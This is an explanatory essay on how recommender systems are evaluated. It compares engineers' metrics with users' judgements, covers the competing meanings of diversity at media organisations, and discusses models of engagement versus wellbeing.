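AUC depends only on these pairs, so it can miss differences that matter to the customer. The order noodles, burgers, salads, dumplings has an AUC of 0.5, and so does burgers, noodles, dumplings, salads. If she looks at just the first restaurant, only the first list succeeds. AUC also treats every wrong item alike. One user told Chen and colleagues that she ignores most bad suggestions, but that one particular food makes her feel so sick that she might not eat at all.

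If a model had a good AUC, the engineers tested it on live traffic and judged it by business indicators such as click-through rate and purchase rate. One engineer called accuracy the most important indicator because it "directly relates to commercial benefits" and shapes users' experience. He and others also worried that people would leave if they kept seeing the same things. They could adjust for diversity with simple rules about categories, but they had no good numerical measure of novelty, so they postponed working on it directly.

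### How users judged the same lists

Users also described accuracy as a match with their interests, but they checked it in their own ways. One looked for an interesting item in the first five or ten places. Others considered how long it took to find something good, how often they ended up ordering, or how much of the list they would never buy. Some paid little attention to the top places, out of habit or distrust, so moving the best restaurant from third place to first may make no difference to them.

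Many users tolerated some inaccuracy as long as they found something before they lost patience. Some would compare more than 30 items, and others would look at no more than five. One said he picks from the top when he is busy and browses for much longer when he is free. An average over all users does not show these differences.

Users were less forgiving about repetition. Almost all said they needed recommendations that were different, and unlike the engineers, they didn't separate diversity from novelty. One had lived in the same place so long that she had tried most of the items on the list. Some valued novelty over accuracy, at least at times, because they already knew their favourites.

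Chen and colleagues conclude that users value diversity and novelty more than practitioners do. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two groups measure quality differently. The researchers report no exercise in which participants ranked the values or traded one off against another, and users may have asked for novelty simply because their lists had too little of it. Some of the same users wanted new things that they would also like. They complained that the platform's attempts at variety looked messy, and one said that irrelevant categories pushed him to leave.

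Earlier evidence also suggests that asking for novelty is different from enjoying it. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand et al., 2014), people compared lists from three common algorithms. Their satisfaction fell as lists seemed more novel and rose as they seemed more diverse. Merging novelty and diversity into "something different", as the Chinese interviewees did, would hide that contrast. *How Do Users Perceive Recommender Systems' Objectives?* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2025) compared standard metrics with users' perceptions of book and film recommendations. The metrics only partly matched those perceptions, and users also understood the objectives differently.

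### Disagreeing about priority, meaning or practice

When an engineer and a user disagree about a value, they may be disagreeing about any of three things:

- **Priority:** they mean the same thing by novelty, but the user would give up more accuracy to get it.
- **Meaning:** both want fairness, but the engineer is thinking of shops' visibility and the user of prices.
- **Practice:** they agree on what privacy is and how much it matters, but only the engineer thinks the platform protects it well enough.

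Each calls for a different response. Changing the weights in the ranking formula could settle the first, but it would do nothing for a user who suspects that she pays more than her neighbour. Sorted this way, the interviews look like this:

| Value | Priority | Meaning | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Probably differs on novelty | Similar for accuracy, looser among users for novelty | Differs |
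| Privacy | Users disagree with one another | Similar, except on inferences | Differs |
| Transparency | Seems lower among users | Differs | Differs |
| Fairness | No clear difference | Differs | Differs |
| Trustworthiness | No clear difference | Similar | Differs |

The groups differ over current practice on all five values, and a ranking exercise would not pick that up.

All ten practitioners stressed privacy. Engineers said they used data only with users' consent and after removing identifying details, and a product manager added that the platform did not need to collect much background information. Users ranged from disclosing as little as possible to having no concerns. Most considered income more private than age or telephone number, and one feared that the system would use her income to show her expensive things.

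The two groups gave nearly identical definitions but disagreed about cases where the system inferred something a user had never disclosed. Practitioners saw this as a normal part of recommendation, while some users felt it violated their privacy. Anonymising the data doesn't address that objection or fears about physical safety. After one user left a bad review, the shopkeeper, who knew where he lived, repeatedly called and threatened him.

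Practitioners took transparency to cover the whole process, from the data to the final list. They gave three reasons against full transparency: simpler models might recommend less well, competitors might copy the design, and users might find the explanation tiring. As a first step, they attached short reasons to items, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating".

Most users agreed that the system was opaque but didn't mind, because little was at stake in choosing lunch. Some wanted to know what personal data the system used, and one wanted an explanation when something went wrong, so that she could tell a mistake from a deliberate attempt to make money. Many hadn't noticed the short reasons given for recommendations or found them uninformative. A label such as "delicious" doesn't explain why the system recommended a dish to a particular customer.

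On fairness, practitioners wanted similar items to get similar exposure and all users to get information of the same quality. They worried that a few popular shops would get nearly all the recommendations and that the other shops would leave the platform. For users, fairness mainly meant not paying more than other people for the same thing. They also objected to shops buying a better place on the list.

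Many of these suspicions lacked direct evidence. Some users believed that regular customers or iPhone owners paid more, and one admitted that she had seen such pricing only on other platforms. The study can't establish whether the platform charged them more, but it does show how the two meanings can conflict. When engineers give an unfamiliar shop more exposure to be fair to it, a user may conclude that the shop paid for that exposure.

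Practitioners and users both took trustworthiness to mean reliability and thought it essential. The platform had one team to check merchants and their goods and others to remove fake reviews. Users still reported counterfeit brands, unhygienic food and shopkeepers who offered a bottle of water or a kebab in return for praise. One user described a set meal that cost 25 yuan in the restaurant but 35 yuan online, where it came without the drink.

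Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to practitioners looking at average performance while users judged the platform by its worst failures. If 99 of 100 recommended restaurants are fine and one makes a customer ill, the average is excellent, but that customer may never order again, even if the average improves further.

### What the interviewees didn't bring up

Chen and colleagues settled on the five values after dropping controllability (the user's ability to steer the system) and autonomy, because interviewees paid them little attention. They suggest that control may not be among users' main concerns on a platform like this one and leave the reasons to later research.

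Their interviews give reason to doubt this. One user described the system's inferences about him as "beyond our control", and another blocked the app's access to any information she considered irrelevant. The researchers partly attribute the tension over privacy to users having so little say over their data. So users did raise control, but the team classified it as privacy. They treated transparency differently, keeping it on the list even though they name 11 of the 20 users as unconcerned about it.

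People can also fail to mention something because they have never had it. A customer who has only scrolled through a ready-made list may not think to ask for a way to change how the app makes it. To check for this, a researcher could ask an open question, then ask about the value by name, and then let people try a working control.

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) used the first two steps in 2022 interviews with 11 people who built recommenders. The researchers asked about everyday work before mentioning fairness, so they could separate what people raised unprompted from what they said when asked. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to the third step. For a week, 19 people used a tool that filtered their feeds on two Chinese platforms, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, and let them undo a block or add a filter. They had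 agreed to install it and received 100 yuan, so their behaviour can't show how many ordinary users would want such a tool. Low use wouldn't show that people don't want it either, since some people value having a control they rarely use.

Practitioners also infer that users don't care about something when few ask about it. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. One engineer doubted that many readers cared how the recommender worked, because only one person, an interested student, had asked about it in the first year. But readers who don't know that a system has chosen their articles are unlikely to ask about it.

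Another participant in those interviews said news sites had given up on letting readers customise their pages because full reader control makes it much harder for the newsroom to promote a story it thinks important. This gives the organisation a reason to withhold control but does not show whether readers want it. In Europe, user control is a legal matter as well as a question of demand. Fabbri and Boratto (2025), in *Auditing Recommender Systems for User Empowerment in Very Large Online Platforms*, note that the Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms duties on both transparency and user control.

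### Whose views these were

All 20 users in the 2021 interviews were aged 20 to 40, and 15 were 30 or younger. Chen and colleagues chose this range because it covered the platform's main users. Seven were students and five worked in software, hardware or algorithms, so some knew a good deal about how recommender systems work. The researchers recruited partly through chat groups devoted to these platforms, which probably brought in people who ordered often and had more reason to be bored with their recommendation lists.

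The sample leaves out older customers, and anyone who had tried the platform and given up on it would have been hard to reach. It also leaves out the shops, whose income depends on the exposure that practitioners and users were discussing. All the practitioners came from one company, and six of the ten were algorithm engineers, whose job was to improve the accuracy figures. The two product managers talked more about balancing different aims, so a sample with more of them might have given accuracy less priority.

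Chen and colleagues argue that at least some of the findings apply to other recommenders, because the platform works in much the same way, but they warn that the Chinese setting and the particular service matter. The reliance on numerical measures seems likely to carry over. Users' tolerance of opacity seems less likely to, since they explained it by the low stakes of ordering food, and someone looking for a job might want to know exactly why a vacancy never appeared.

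### Whether accuracy still comes first

Academic research still evaluates recommenders largely by accuracy. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) cites a review of work from 2017 to 2022, most of which used only a few metrics and relied heavily on past records, and reports that measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes accuracy, calculated from clicks and similar behaviour, as still the dominant way to evaluate recommenders.

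*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities universally agreed that platforms give priority to long-term business outcomes. Their standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later. Accurate recommendations matter because they are supposed to keep people coming back. The Chinese engineers of 2021 had similar priorities when they put purchases ahead of AUC.

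Short-term figures usually lead to the right decision. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to signals of quality or relevance. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people gradually came back less often. But at first they put more effort into refining their queries, so a team that counted that extra activity as success would have kept the worse results.

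Feeding survey answers into the ranking can narrow the gap between engineers' measures and users' judgement. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta reports checking its earlier rules for guessing people's interests against survey answers. Only 48.3% of the videos that the rules marked as a match were matches according to users. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

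*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports gains in both watch time and questionnaire satisfaction. These results show that companies can improve several measures together, but not which one a company would sacrifice if satisfaction rose and retention fell. Meta's account, however, lists retention among the company's top-level metrics. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate how much engagement the service's recommender generates and treats that engagement as value to the firm, but makes no precise claim about the recommender's effect on viewers' welfare.

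Novelty is also becoming easier to measure. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) proposes a measure of curiosity, based on the theory that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know. The measure matched people's own reports in a survey, and a recommender that used it increased engagement on a major video-streaming platform. Curiosity differs from novelty, since a person can be curious about the next episode of a familiar series, but the result weakens one reason the engineers gave in 2021 for leaving novelty until later.

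In newsrooms, accuracy competes more with other values. Two of the nine organisations in the interviews by Kareem and colleagues didn't personalise their recommendations at all, and one of these had removed personalisation after six months because it conflicted with the organisation's ethos. Twelve of the 15 participants described rules that override the algorithm's choices, and in most organisations editors were central to shaping the system. At one of them, the recommender linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day because the texts were similar, but the editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate.

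Even there, what a team improves may depend on what it can measure. A participant from a product team wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform, but said the team could optimise only fairly short-term results such as clicks and plays. *Balancing Needs and Values*, a study of Dutch news organisations, likewise found a tendency to favour technical aspects that serve immediate business goals. It attributed this to practical constraints rather than unwillingness to consider other values.

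## What diversity means to the people who build media recommenders

Nine of the 15 engineers and product owners whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed at news organisations brought up the importance of diversity, but they meant different things by it. One connected a lack of diversity with news fatigue, because readers who see too many articles about wars may visit less often. Two mentioned articles from different sources or with different positions on the same topic. Another, whose organisation doesn't personalise its recommendations, was content with an imperfect match as long as readers saw more of what was on offer. Adding articles on other topics might relieve fatigue from war coverage without showing readers different positions on the war.

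### Two lists from the same four categories

Diversity is difference among the recommended items, so anyone who asks for it has to say how the items should differ. Four kinds come up often in media:

| Kind | How the items differ | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Topic or genre | A label such as "politics" or "comedy" |
| Source | Who published or made them | The publisher or author |
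| Viewpoint | The position they take on an issue | Which issue, and which position |
| Culture | The background of the people who make them or appear in them | Personal details, which are often sensitive |

Novelty and serendipity differ from diversity because they depend on the person who receives the items. Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Where are the Values?*, describe novel items as ones the user didn't know before, and serendipity as coming across something interesting without planning to. Ten unfamiliar articles about one football club are novel but hardly diverse, and a diverse list of ten articles isn't novel if the reader finished them all yesterday. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) notes, however, that the meaning of serendipity varies between models, and that measures of news diversity range from diversity of interpretations to diversity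 of sources.

Category is the easiest kind to count, but there is more than one way to count it. Take two lists of ten articles:

| | Politics | Sport | Arts | Science | Number of categories | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.85 bits |
| List B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.36 bits |

Both lists cover four categories, so a simple count treats them as equally diverse. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the articles are spread. If *p* is the share of the list in a category, then

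entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the categories)

For list A, this is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85. A list with a single category scores 0, and an even split among four categories scores 2.

Another common measure, intra-list diversity, is the average difference between pairs of items in a list. Ten articles make 45 pairs. If two articles count as different when their categories differ, list A has 35 differing pairs, for a score of 0.78, and list B has 24, for a score of 0.53.

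None of these numbers measures the range of viewpoints. The four politics articles in list A might all support the same tax plan, while the seven in list B take seven different positions on it. If an editor replaced the four in list A with four politics articles opposing the plan, every figure would stay the same.

### Twelve people at three Dutch organisations

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, asked practitioners which of these things they meant by diversity. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they interviewed 12 people at three public service media organisations in the Netherlands: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. Four of the 12 worked on the business side, three were product owners, three developed the technology and two selected content. All three organisations were building a recommender or considering one. The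 researchers chose public organisations because they expected them to agree with one another more than with, for example, a commercial music service.

Participants first talked about their organisation's mission and its recommenders. They then acted as a recommender, choosing a diverse set of five items from 15 while thinking aloud. The researchers kept the instructions vague and did not describe the user, because they wanted to see what participants would ask about.

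The three organisations had different goals for their recommendations, and diversity had a different job in each:

| Organisation | What it wanted from recommendations | Where diversity came in |
|---|---|---|
| News organisation | A well-informed public, and readers who find important news they missed | Mainly in choosing and reporting the stories, before any recommender selects them |
| Broadcaster | Viewers who recognise themselves in the programmes and also learn about people unlike them | In what each viewer sees, though the viewer decides what to watch |
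| Library | More people reading, and people reading more | In serving different kinds of reader, and in correcting for a catalogue with many white, male American authors |

The aspects that participants considered fall into three groups. Some belong to the item, such as its topic, the place it covers, its language, its difficulty and its date. Others belong to people, whether users, creators or subjects of an item. The rest concern the wider world, such as current events and the balance of power in society. All 12 participants mentioned topic and ten mentioned viewpoint, but only six mentioned cultural background and four mentioned ethnicity. Participants often used culture, ethnicity and nationality interchangeably. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't treat these counts as a ranking, since the 15 items on the table could have influenced what participants thought of.

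Participants also described diversity in opposing ways. Ten talked about recommending items that resemble users or suit their tastes, and six about items that differ from what users know. A novel with a gay protagonist may offer recognition to a gay reader and broaden a straight reader's outlook, and participants described both as diversity. A measure of distance from the user's reading history could score the novel low for the first reader and high for the second.

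One library employee picked five books about LGBTQ life in different cultures and periods, a selection that is uniform in theme but varied in culture. Others looked for diversity inside a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Several treated programmes about minorities as diverse in themselves, whatever else was on the list. A measure that compares pairs of items can't capture either of these last two ideas.

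People also wanted less variety in some cases. The news organisation did not want a mixture of good and bad journalism, and someone at the library wanted books that fit the time a reader has. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest holding one aspect steady and varying another, for instance by showing several viewpoints on one topic.

Participants often said that a list should be "diverse enough", but whether it is depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the four categories in the earlier example are political parties with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the seats in parliament. List A then matches those shares exactly. A list split 3-3-2-2 has higher entropy, 1.97 bits, but gives the smallest party twice its share. One broadcaster employee favoured representing parties roughly as they are represented in government. Someone who wants every party to get an equal hearing would choose the flatter list,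 and calculating entropy cannot settle which list is better.

For these reasons, Vrijenhoek and colleagues think a standard definition is unlikely. They suggest that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s for ideas whose proper meaning people keep disputing. They advise each organisation to decide what diversity means for it and to state that meaning clearly.

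The interviews support the claim that "diversity" has many meanings, although vague instructions were likely to produce varied answers. The organisations were also at different stages of their plans, and 11 of the 12 participants were white and nine were men. It is less clear whether narrower standards are unachievable. Broadcasters could agree on how to measure the share of programmes set outside the big cities even if they disagreed about how large that share should be.

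### What the mandate asks for and what a system can count

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) looks at how public broadcasters handle this in practice. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, interviewed 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European public broadcasters, mostly in 2021. These organisations have public duties that commercial services lack, including diversity. On a fixed schedule, a broadcaster could place a worthy programme between two popular ones and rely on viewers not to change channel. With on-demand viewing, recommenders have to help put such programmes in front of viewers.

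Most of the broadcasters that used recommenders measured diversity in some way, but they had no common definition or metric. They mostly counted distinct items or categories rather than viewpoints or groups of people. Interviewees said they lacked the labels to count viewpoints or groups, and thought it better to address representation when commissioning programmes. Genre labels are fairly easy to produce, but labelling items by political position takes more detail and can cause political trouble.

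VRT, the public broadcaster for Flanders, measured diversity by scoring how strongly each user favoured each category, such as comedy or documentaries, and then calculating the entropy of those scores. The measure tracks what people watch over time instead of what a single list of recommendations offers. VRT liked it partly because staff could explain it to others.

Some teams also use inter-list diversity, the number of distinct items recommended across all readers divided by the total number of recommendations. If 100 readers all receive the same ten varied articles, the score is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If each reader receives ten articles on a single topic and no article goes to two people, the score is 1, even though every reader's list is narrow. In interviews by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, an employee of the Dutch broadcaster had noticed coworkers confusing giving different people different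 things with showing one person several perspectives.

At the BBC, editors' judgement eventually replaced metrics at one stage of developing a news recommender. In 2018 a data science team began work on a system to suggest further articles to people reading a news story. The team tested prototypes on measures of relevance, novelty, recency and both intra-list and inter-list diversity. The editors disliked some of the prototypes that scored higher. They sometimes asked for more depth and sometimes for more breadth, and the data scientists had to interpret what that meant.

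The team then asked editorial staff to grade each list as unacceptable, inappropriate, satisfactory or appropriate, and to explain why. The editors' target was no unacceptable lists and at most 10% inappropriate ones. This made the editors' idea of public service the standard, including parts that nobody had managed to write down. But editors can review only a small sample, and would struggle to judge a system that gives every reader a different list. Once the system was live, the team compared versions partly by how often people clicked, which its members considered a rough proxy for satisfaction.

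NPO, the body that oversees public broadcasting in the Netherlands, had trouble at an earlier stage. For *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten attended its design meetings, read project documents and interviewed staff and users. The short paper is undated and cites nothing later than 2019. The leading value in the planned redesign was pluriformity, a Dutch policy term for a range of views and groups, and participants spent much time in meetings discussing what it meant for a recommender.

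The algorithm then in use combined five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, the share of a programme that people watched, and public values. The public values factor came from users' ratings on eight values, including pluriformity. Harbers and colleagues don't report the weights, but if the five factors had counted equally, and the eight values too, pluriformity would have made up one fortieth of the score. The developers didn't know how to turn pluriformity into code and thought somebody else should work that out, while most others on the project knew too little about programming to know what the developers needed.

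So an organisation can put diversity first in its documents but give it almost no influence over what people see. If the project team had ranked its values, the ranking would have reflected only the priority stated in the documents.

Commercial publishers have similar difficulties. *Measuring the success of Recommender Systems for Media* (Schjøtt Hansen and Helberger, 2023) summarises an April 2022 workshop with six European media organisations, both commercial and public. Participants said that clicks remained the usual standard, particularly when a company buys its recommender from a supplier, and that the available benchmarks measured diversity simplistically or not at all.

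One large Danish publisher had drawn up four groups of values to balance: ethical, journalistic, economic and technical. The journalistic values included pluralism, truthfulness and sensation. The workshop summary suggests that a publisher may prioritise different values in different parts of its site. For example, the front page could favour breadth while a box under an article favours relevance. A single ranking of values for the whole site would then not describe either part accurately.

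### What researchers study

The same preference for what is easy to count shows up in academic work. Bauer and colleagues searched for papers on news recommenders in April 2022 and kept 183 that dealt with something beyond accuracy. They found 40 values. Diversity led by a wide margin:

| Value | Papers that address it |
|---|---|
| Diversity | 62 |
| Recency | 39 |
| Changes in a user's interests over time | 26 |
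| Serendipity | 20 |
| Transparency | 18 |
| Trust | 18 |
| Novelty | 15 |
| Democracy | 10 |
| Privacy | 9 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Fatigue | 1 |

Topic diversity came up 34 times and viewpoint diversity 19 times. Every other kind, including diversity of sources, people, events, authors and gender, came up five times or fewer. Only one paper was about news fatigue, the reason one of the engineers gave for wanting variety.

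These figures show what researchers have worked on, which isn't the same as what people think is most important. Bauer and colleagues wonder whether diversity gets so much attention because it is fairly easy to build in. They also left out papers only about accuracy or clicks, so the table doesn't show how diversity compares with relevance in the field as a whole.

Researchers also proposed values more often than they measured them. They designed algorithms with diversity in mind in 34 papers, but only 11 papers in the whole collection used intra-list similarity, the standard measure of diversity. Few researchers asked people what they wanted. Fifteen papers included user studies and five were based on interviews, only one of which involved news readers.

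### Editors' views in 2026

More recent interviews suggest that practitioners care about the kind of diversity they can influence. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. Participants at German broadcasters with their own apps and websites talked about widening what people see. One wanted one in five recommendations to be a wildcard from outside the user's usual range. Another wanted users to have access to everything on offer as well as their personal selection.

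People who don't control distribution emphasise a different kind of diversity. An editor at a commercial news company said that recommendation was a matter for the publisher. A journalist in China said that if her organisation uploads ten videos about a landslide in Nepal, the platform decides who sees which one. For her, good journalism meant covering a subject in depth and from several angles. Diverse coverage and diverse recommendations are both worth having, but a survey that asked these people to rate "diversity" would not distinguish between them.

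Some participants also worried about recommendations differing too much between readers. One described public service journalism as a campfire where people can talk about the same events. Trying to maximise inter-list diversity would work against that shared conversation, because the measure falls when everyone gets the same front page.

Generative AI adds a complication because a newsroom can now give different readers different versions of the same article. Yu and colleagues had language models adapt 12 articles for five types of reader. The models kept the main idea but only about 75% of the points the researchers had marked as essential. Instructing them to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points. Of the essential points that Google's Gemini included in its versions for language learners or specialists, about a third appeared in only one of the two, although a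 recommender's log would list both versions as the same story.

Variety can also disappear before there is anything to recommend. One journalist's AI tool couldn't find sources in Arabic, and another time it answered her research question using only her own earlier articles. Most participants treated such gaps as technical faults that a better prompt or model would fix, although they readily saw a threat to diversity when AI personalised the news for audiences.

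### Naming the kind and the cost

Hardly anyone in these studies spoke against diversity, but they agreed less about which kind they wanted. At one organisation in the interviews by Kareem and colleagues, a rule removes political titles from the recommendations for people who liked a political programme, because the organisation doesn't want to promote any political persuasion. The rule stops the system from feeding people one side of politics, but also from showing them the other side. A team that wanted diversity of viewpoint would have to do nearly the opposite. Staff at the library in the Dutch interviews disagreed about whether the library should steer someone who reads only comics and manga towards literature.

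The loss of relevance is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from NPO. By 2021 it was asking a panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens to rate programmes from 1 to 100 for public value, which included the range of people and viewpoints in them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, NPO's experiments showed that when the system gave public value too much weight, far fewer people watched its recommendations than when it followed the viewing of similar users. NPO settled on a low proportion of public value. The institute's account includes no figures, and public value is broader than diversity, so the experiments don't show how much viewpoint diversity alone reduces relevance.

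As with relevance and wellbeing, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the amounts. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of playing each suggestion that fits her habits and a 4% chance of playing a wildcard. Five familiar suggestions average 0.5 plays. Swapping one for a wildcard lowers that to 0.44 (a 12% drop), and swapping three lowers it to 0.32 (a 36% drop). An editor could accept the 12% drop but refuse the 36% drop.

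Diversity doesn't always require a trade-off, and in the 2014 experiment by Ekstrand and others it was associated with higher satisfaction. Bauer and colleagues also cite work at a newspaper in which researchers added the editorial value of "dynamism", meaning timely and fresh articles, to a recommender without losing accuracy. This doesn't show that readers would click just as often on opinions they dislike.

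None of the interviewers asked practitioners how much relevance they would give up for a particular kind of diversity. It is even less certain what audiences would give up. The broadcasters in the 2022 study were sure that their audiences wanted personalisation, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found little published evidence for this. Most users interviewed at NPO did want personalised recommendations, and most had heard of pluriformity only vaguely or not at all. They might still want programmes with a range of views, but asking them to rank "pluriformity" would mostly test whether they knew the word.

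## Wellbeing, and the gap between what people choose and what they endorse

When NPO's system gave public value more weight, fewer people watched its recommendations. Viewers may not have wanted those programmes, or they may have wanted them but picked something easier when they were tired. The viewing figures would look the same either way. A broadcaster that cares about its viewers' wellbeing needs to know which it was, and first has to decide what it means by wellbeing.

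### Pleasure, satisfaction, wellbeing and mental health

Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define wellbeing, and researchers have stretched the word to cover things that can move in opposite directions:

| What researchers measure | Period it covers | Example of a survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | The time spent on one item | How happy does this post make you feel? |
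| Satisfaction with the service | One item, or recent use | Was this post worth your time? |
| Wellbeing | Life as a whole | Do you agree that "The conditions of my life are excellent"? |
| Mental health | The past two weeks | How often have you felt down, depressed or hopeless? |

The statement about the conditions of one's life comes from the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and others published in 1985. The scale measures only part of wellbeing, since relationships and meaning need separate questions. The question about feeling depressed comes from the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression.

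People can like an app even when their wellbeing is poor. Someone can laugh at short videos until two in the morning, rate the app highly, and have a worse week because she is short of sleep. Someone else may be seriously depressed and still be right that the app is good.

The older evidence on social media and wellbeing is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite a 2009 study of more than 2,000 students that associated use with higher life satisfaction, and a 2017 study that associated it with a small drop in self-reported mental health, 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. In a 2020 experiment, people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks spent more time with others offline and reported better subjective wellbeing. But they gave up the whole platform, including reading friends' posts and writing their own, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the recommender.

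### How more viewing can mean less benefit

A platform designed solely to benefit its users could still harm them if it measured benefit by how much they used it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

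The model divides a viewer into an impulsive side ("system 1") and a forward-looking side ("system 2"). She watches one video after another, and three things determine how the session goes:

1. While she is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her forward-looking side. It also costs her *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, so she gains *v* − *W*.
2. After each video there is a chance *q* that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos.
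3. After each video there is also a chance *p* that she goes straight on to the next one on impulse, without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". It adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average after she has had enough, and each of those costs her *W*.

Adding up the two parts of the session gives:

videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

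Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. Only the moreishness changes:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, she watches more and benefits less. At 0.9, a visit would average 19 videos and leave her 4 worse off than if she had done something else. She foresees this and stops opening the app. The platform's engagement figures would rise steadily until a heavy user abruptly quit.

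Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the videos had no moreishness but held her interest for an average of 14 videos instead of ten, she would again watch 14, and her benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The platform can't use the length of her sessions to tell these two cases apart.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, because gripping videos are often better videos. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 to 1.7 when *p* is 0.5 and to 1.82 when *p* is 0.8. As the number of videos climbs from 10 to 11 to 14, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 and then falls to 4.2, so more engagement helps her at first and then hurts her.

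Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the preferences of system 2 as the viewer's "actual" ones, although one could also describe her as having two conflicting sets of preferences. Their model leaves room for fun, since system 2, the forward-looking side, may place a high value on silly videos after a hard day. But it always gives precedence to her considered judgement, even if she makes that judgement out of guilt about wasting time and was enjoying herself.

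The model also assumes that she can predict how a typical visit will turn out. If moreishness were 0.9 but she expected 0.5, she would open the app, watch 19 videos on average and lose 4 each time. She would then be among the platform's most engaged users.

### Letting people weight the values in their feed

One way to learn what a user's considered judgement favours is to let her build a feed from it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the 2025 study by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues in which users weighted 19 values, took those values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory holds that people in all cultures recognise the same basic values and differ in how they prioritise them. He arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours share a motivation and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. They form four groups:

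| Group | Some of its values, in the study's wording | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Tradition, lawfulness, personal security | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how strongly each post on X expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's place in the feed depended on the weighted sum of its scores. For example, a post about a nurse who wins an award might score 4 for caring and 5 for achievement. Its weighted sum would be 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for a user who weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, and 1 + 5 = 6 for a user who weights caring at 0.25 and achievement at 1.

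Posts that have nothing to do with a value and posts that contradict it both score 0. A recipe and a cruel joke could therefore both score 0 for caring, and turning up the caring slider would not rank the joke below the recipe.

In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American users of X completed a 57-item values questionnaire. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves, using between one and 19 sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several.

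These figures show that the weights made a noticeable difference, but recognising a feed doesn't mean preferring it or being better off with it. Each participant also used the system in a single session.

A person's priorities in life are a poor guide to what they want from a particular feed. Among the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, the weights they set correlated only moderately with their personal values (0.39 on average). Interviews with 13 other people help to explain why. One turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned its slider down, expecting other users on the platform to bring out the worst in any discussion of it.

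X's order gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty. Users' settings boosted self-transcendence most, and the resulting order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical). The researchers conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also have produced a correlation near zero, so the two orders are unrelated rather than opposed. Users could also re-rank only the posts that X's algorithm had already chosen.

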